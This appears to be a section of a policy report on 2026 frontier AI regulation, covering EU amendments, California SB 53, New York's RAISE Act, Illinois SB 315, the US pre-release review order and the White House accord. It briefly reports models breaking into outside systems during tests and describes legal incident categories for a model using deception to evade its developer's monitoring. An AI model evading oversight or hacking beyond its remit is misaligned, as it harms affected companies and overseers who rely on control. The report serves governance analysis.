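In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The Council attributed the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

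The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, nothing already in force was rolled back. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the 10^25 rule, showed no amendment as of July 27, and the Commission's new powers began on schedule on August 2.

One of the two changes that affect developers removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Council considered this power unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect." The Commission can still write its own common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

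The AI Office also gained more responsibility. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, with some exceptions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, national authorities generally supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model. The office also oversees AI within very large online platforms and search engines. PPC Land reports that it has opened three complaint routes for the systems it supervises.

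### Cost, vagueness and self-assessment

The law firm Latham & Watkins argues that the Code asks too much of companies, with detailed requirements that may conflict with how they already organize compliance, yet leaves important questions open, such as when an incident is serious enough to report. It is harder to address both complaints than either one alone, because clearer rules are usually more detailed. There is now a template for reporting incidents involving models with systemic risk, but it does not settle which borderline cases count.

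The Commission responds to concerns about cost by saying that the Code is voluntary and should make compliance cheaper. Smaller companies can also submit less detailed reports. According to Bertuzzi, the US government raised a more fundamental objection, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies can decline to sign, but they must still comply with the Act if they want to offer their models in the EU.

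CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defends the Code as a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices." AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make companies' practices safer. Some evidence suggests that it has at least changed what they write. OpenAI, for example, covers harmful manipulation only in the framework it wrote for regulators. It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI also tests and releases models differently as a result.

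A more serious weakness is that the developer makes most of the important judgments. It writes the risk scenarios, sets the tiers, chooses the safety margin, selects the outside evaluators and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code limits this freedom by requiring financially independent evaluators and giving officials a nearly complete record. The AI Office should receive in full the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and can then question the developer's reasoning or run its own tests.

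That requires skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for a much larger AI Office, with 100 staff in its AI safety unit alone, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise. Under its preamble, the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the preamble includes no figure and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

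## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Soon after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have regulated frontier models more strictly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a much milder law, SB 53. New York and Illinois now have laws closely modeled on SB 53. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let each developer write its own safety framework, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

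### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute, along with some fine-tuned models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's direct control. It would therefore not have applied to copies that users had downloaded.

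SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's second bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer up to 10% of its spending on training compute, and later violations up to 30%. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

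The bill would have applied not only to developers but also to operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have updated the definition of a covered model and set standards for auditors. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

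In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people use a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted rules based on evidence, and commissioned the expert report that later advised against relying on compute alone.

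SB 53 does little to address either objection. It uses the same compute threshold, exempts smaller companies from most duties, and applies regardless of whether people use a model for critical decisions or simple tasks. Its main change is to require much less of developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

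### Who SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

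Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. The model in the earlier example, trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would therefore become a frontier model if further training added a little over 4% to its compute.

Leading developers can now easily pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. At the end of 2025, even SpaceXAI, the smallest user in Epoch AI's study, could have performed that many in about five days by using all its chips for one training run at 40% of their peak speed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law applied to five to eight companies.

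Developers in both tiers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must include only basic information, such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

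The revenue test leaves a gap because a startup could raise billions of dollars from investors, sell almost nothing, and train the world's most capable model while remaining in the lower tier, which does not require a safety framework. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the startup would not face them even if it failed to publish the basic report. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a well-funded startup may be at the frontier.

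### A developer bound by its own rules

Under SB 53, a framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews them before release or extensive internal use, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. CSIS, for example, reads it as requiring developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluation.

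The law becomes stricter once the framework exists, because the developer must "implement" and "comply with" what it wrote. Suppose Calder, the invented developer from the biological weapons example, promises to test its model on 60 volunteers and to treat a twofold improvement among novices as dangerous. If it tests only 12 volunteers, California can fine it for breaking its own rule. But if Calder had set the threshold at a threefold improvement, its result of 2.3 times would have required no extra safeguards, and the state could not have demanded a lower threshold.

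Calder could also raise the threshold after seeing the result. It would not need permission, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Critics could then object publicly, which they could not do if a company changed its rules quietly.

SB 53 may also encourage vague promises, because the attorney general can enforce "We will test 60 volunteers" but not "we may conduct human trials." Companies had a reason to prefer vague wording even before the law existed, and xAI had already changed "would" to "may." New York's law is slightly stronger, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

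Even so, SB 53 turns some voluntary practices into legal duties. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it broke only its own commitment. CSIS lists Grok 4 among the models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a similar release today would violate SB 53 unless xAI published the required information elsewhere. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition can apply to claims a company makes outside its official framework.

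Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The company warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Five months later, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law requires companies to explain their safeguards, but not to make such a promise.

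### Incidents, internal models and whistleblowers

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and give California regular information about models that a company uses only for its own research, which the EU's rules might not cover.

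The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

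The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers in both tiers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This definition is narrow enough that, under the first category, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been harmed. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. Wiener's bill originally covered more incidents, but lawmakers limited several categories to cases of actual harm. That change became important in 2026, when models broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

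SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

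Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, so outside testers and auditors do not have them. Outside evaluators are also not on the list of people to whom an employee may report. The protections therefore might not have covered Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, for his contact with the evaluator METR.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. OpenAI plans to spend about that much on compute every ten minutes in 2026, so unless the state finds many violations, a leading developer is likely to worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

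### What the public can see after the first year

Because of SB 53, anyone can now read the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators and compare them with the companies' other policies.

Outsiders will find it much harder to see whether companies are reporting incidents. California's public records law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the state. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and companies' names removed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Outsiders may then learn how many incidents the state reviewed in 2026, but probably not which companies reported them or whether any company failed to report one.

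### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

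Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity." The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

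The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans releasing dangerous models. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Legislators also removed the whistleblower protections, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity because such protections are cheap and effective.

In other respects New York is now stricter than California. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating.

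A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law. Large developers will pay for the office, and every two years they must file with it a disclosure statement naming their major owners and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The requirement is closer to business registration than to a safety license, since the statement does not have to show that a model is safe.

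The office can also write rules, which may be New York's most important addition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the department may consider requiring more reporting or publication. California would generally need a new law to make similar changes.

### How Illinois kept its audit

These bills softened as they moved through the legislatures, and their outside audit requirements are one example. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener tried again with a smaller requirement. An earlier version of his second bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, then sent the attorney general a summary. Lawmakers chose 2030 to give the small AI auditing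 industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

In September 2025, California lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 to meet objections from the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the requirement had matched the emphasis on independent evaluation in the report Governor Newsom commissioned. New York's bill also originally required outside auditors, and legislators there removed that requirement too.

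Illinois kept the requirement for independent audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028. The law also includes rules on auditors' access to information, record-keeping and the publication of audit results, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

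The audit requirement survived partly because lawmakers made it easier for companies to accept. The X Radio reports that lawmakers responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include, added protections for proprietary information, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

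| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
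| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

A compliance audit can catch a developer breaking its framework but cannot fix a weak framework. The developer also hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Because companies release new models every few months, an annual audit will often examine decisions about models they have already replaced.

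Two other states are considering similar bills. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits and cover developers based on how much they spend on compute, but it is far from passing. Massachusetts's S 2630 would use California's thresholds and keep outside evaluation optional.

### Trade secrets and a patchwork of rules

Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for changes to the bill in a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state. They also argued that companies should not have to disclose confidential information or justify withholding it.

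Wiener replied that companies could publish their frameworks in redacted form to protect intellectual property. The law also allows redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to the internal-use reports. The office receives only summaries of the assessments, which limits what a thief could learn, though no state office can rule out theft. The requirement to justify redactions is worth keeping because, without it, readers might not know whether a company had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

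The trade groups said $1 million was an excessive fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The first complaint is overstated, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A correction period would make sense for a missing date or a broken link. But if it applied to every violation, a company could release a model without a risk report and publish the report two months later without penalty.

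Companies also object to rules that differ between states. OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, but they stressed the need for federal rules that would override state laws, according to Brookings. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an "emerging patchwork."

Supporters reply that the states are creating a common standard. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core template. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer would have little reason to write a separate framework for the rest of the country.

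So far the supporters have the better argument. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours can meet the usual deadline in all three states, and one detailed framework could serve all three laws. The extra filings and the Illinois audit add costs that are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The patchwork would become a more serious problem if New York's new office wrote rules that conflicted with other states' rules.

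The Daily Herald reports that Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests." Some federal proposals would override the state laws, which could end the differences between them but also remove Illinois's audit requirement before audits begin. California similarly bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves all AI regulation for the state.

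## Federal review of models before release in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate what developers write and report. Federal scientists test the models themselves, often before release, although no law requires developers to let them. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation from its first day, set up a review of the most capable models in June 2026 and forced two of them off the market ten days later.

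### Testing by agreement

The government's civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

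By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The announcement mentions voluntary improvements to products but no power to delay a release.

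The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

### Why the administration changed course

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber showed that models could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes such models as the catalyst for the new policy.

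The White House first considered stricter versions of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Another would have given the government 90 days with each model, but Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

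The final order cut the period to 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. They can avoid a delay only if the government tests a model while the developer makes its own final checks. A 90-day wait would have hurt a developer far more, and might have ended its lead over rivals. Thirty days is also long enough for useful work, since it slightly exceeds the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

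### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities." The agencies set a threshold on it, and the director of the NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Because the order does not use a compute threshold, it can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify. The benchmark does not measure any danger except cyberattacks, so the help that Calder's model gave novices with biological weapons would not make the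 model qualify.

Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. These partners might include banks, hospitals and utilities that need time to fix their software before attackers can use the model against them. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

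The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which can happen well before the public release. Suppose Calder plans to give a new model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1. If Calder grants the full 30 days, the government receives the model on September 1, two months before the public does.

Only part of this process is voluntary:

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
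|---|---|---|
| Assessment against the classified benchmark | NSA and other agencies | No |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | NSA director | No |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes |

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," so a company might not learn how its model scored. But the government does not have unreleased models, so it can test them only if developers cooperate.

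The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or other permission for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the administration could lawfully have created such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by asking Congress for a new one. But the clause limits only Section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have by law, including the power to control exports.

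### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the government.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the department cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to create cyber threats.

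Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. It could hardly have checked every user's nationality in an hour and a half. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models.

The government had therefore used an export rule to take a product away from everyone, with no AI statute and almost no notice. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an AI governance consultant writes that Anthropic customers such as banks and hospitals discovered that the government could cut off a critical supplier without published criteria or a defined way to get it back.

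### Customer-by-customer approval

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to make the model available to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

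All this happened before the agencies had finished the framework. Later in July, CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, both restricted-access programs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and notes that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources said otherwise. If those sources are right, officials were doing more than the order describes, which is choosing partners in collaboration with developers.

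De Mooy counts roughly 100 organizations approved for early access and says that no criteria for joining them have been published. Early access helps a bank or software company repair its systems, but it also gives the company a better tool than its competitors have. Smaller firms, academic researchers and civil society groups are less able to negotiate for a place.

### A framework the public cannot read

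An official confirmed at the start of August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than a month later, the White House had not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

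The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, both asked for the framework to be published. According to a Politico report summarized in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the review would cover only top-tier models from US developers. A foreign model with similar hacking abilities would then not be reviewed.

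Altman has confirmed one review under the new arrangements, of GPT-6 Astra. He said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it," and called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI itself made the later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Companies can keep reviews secret, so a model released without any mention of a review may still have had one.

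In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, news reports suggested that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

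### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that federal review amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He accepts that no single step created a license, but argues that the administration now sets the standards, influences who receives a model early, and has decided when a company could release one to the public. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products at 90 minutes' notice.

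Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The news site Axios, in *AI+ Government*, describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes company by company, without clear rules.

The order disclaims licensing, and the White House describes participation as voluntary. In late September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies that day and spoke of "self-policing." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

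Conner has the stronger argument for June and July, when one company withdrew its models under a government order and another postponed a public launch until officials agreed to it. The evidence since August is more limited. Astra reached the public after a review, and Altman praised the process. His praise is not conclusive, because a company that feared the government would also have good reason to speak well of the process.

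A formal licensing system would also give developers some protection. It would normally tell them what they had to prove, require the regulator to give reasons for a refusal and let them appeal. Under the current arrangements, a developer can face similar restrictions without these protections. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if a 30-day review took 60 days.

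### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Fears that the government might treat companies selectively come partly from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In contract negotiations, Anthropic asked that its models not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk to national security.

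The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation and Hegseth's directive that defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated administrative law and the company's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. According to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon can therefore still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

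Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refusing the Democratic National Committee.

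The California ruling makes such fears more credible, but it does not prove that the June export controls were retaliation. Conner himself says the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, but it did so through a request rather than an order like the one it gave Anthropic. It may have treated the companies differently because Fable was already public, or because of the dispute. The government could help outsiders judge by publishing its reasons.

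### What needs to stay secret

Review by the executive branch has advantages. The administration finished the framework two months after signing the order, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. The NSA can also draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from NYU's Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark could become the basis of a workable mandatory system. It says this would be a sturdier foundation than Biden's order because the government could measure when a model had become dangerous.

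Semafor's commentary is less critical of the secrecy than most. It argues that the government has little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. In its view, the review is mainly valuable for giving officials a head start on new tools for cyberattack and defense, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is plausible, since a memorandum Trump signed on June 5 directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. But that head start also gives the reviewers a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to use a model's hacking abilities has a reason to keep quiet about them even when the public needs to know.

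De Mooy agrees that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical details should remain classified. For decades, however, the government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests treating AI the same way. The government would publish the kinds of capabilities that trigger a review and set a time limit for reviews. Once the limit passed, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Each year, the public would learn how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

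This is a sensible division. Publishing the test questions could let developers train their models on them, and publishing a newly found flaw could help attackers. Publishing a deadline, an appeal or an annual count would reveal neither the questions nor the flaw. Publishing a precise threshold carries some risk, because a developer might try to keep its model's score just below it. Officials could instead publish a general description and keep the exact score classified.

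### CAISI's smaller public role

The civilian testers have become less visible as the NSA's role has grown. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

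Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and funding. Both could happen, and interference would be hard to detect without published assessments.

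Some work connected with the center still reaches the public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the center, about chemistry knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The classified federal benchmark would not detect this weakness because it measures only cyber abilities.

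## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page promise to check the safeguards on advanced AI models. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a Democratic AI safety bill. Federal law still does not require developers to keep such promises. The two most detailed proposals to require this would also override state laws, and the override has become the hardest part to agree on.

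### Four layers of promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's new official term for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the company leaders who signed it were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

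1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers

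The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done during tests that summer.

These promises address a weakness, since SaferAI found that companies could most easily improve their frameworks by adopting the internal audits and board committees used in older industries. Their effect depends on the company. OpenAI's board, for example, already had a Safety and Security Committee, so the fourth layer may add little there.

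The accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find, and it has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that Calder's filters work as intended, even if Calder intended them to block only the crudest requests for weapons advice. If the auditor found a serious fault, the board committee would have to make sure it was fixed, but the accord does not require the company to delay a release in the meantime.

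Several important companies are missing from the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon have both published safety frameworks. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution."

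Some steps since then fit the third layer. The White House's SI Force set its December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors, and in November OpenAI arranged for four outside organizations to assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI might have done this without the accord, because it had already faced criticism over outside evaluation.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

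Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, against companies that broke their own privacy policies. To use it against a company that broke a voluntary promise about AI, the FTC would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

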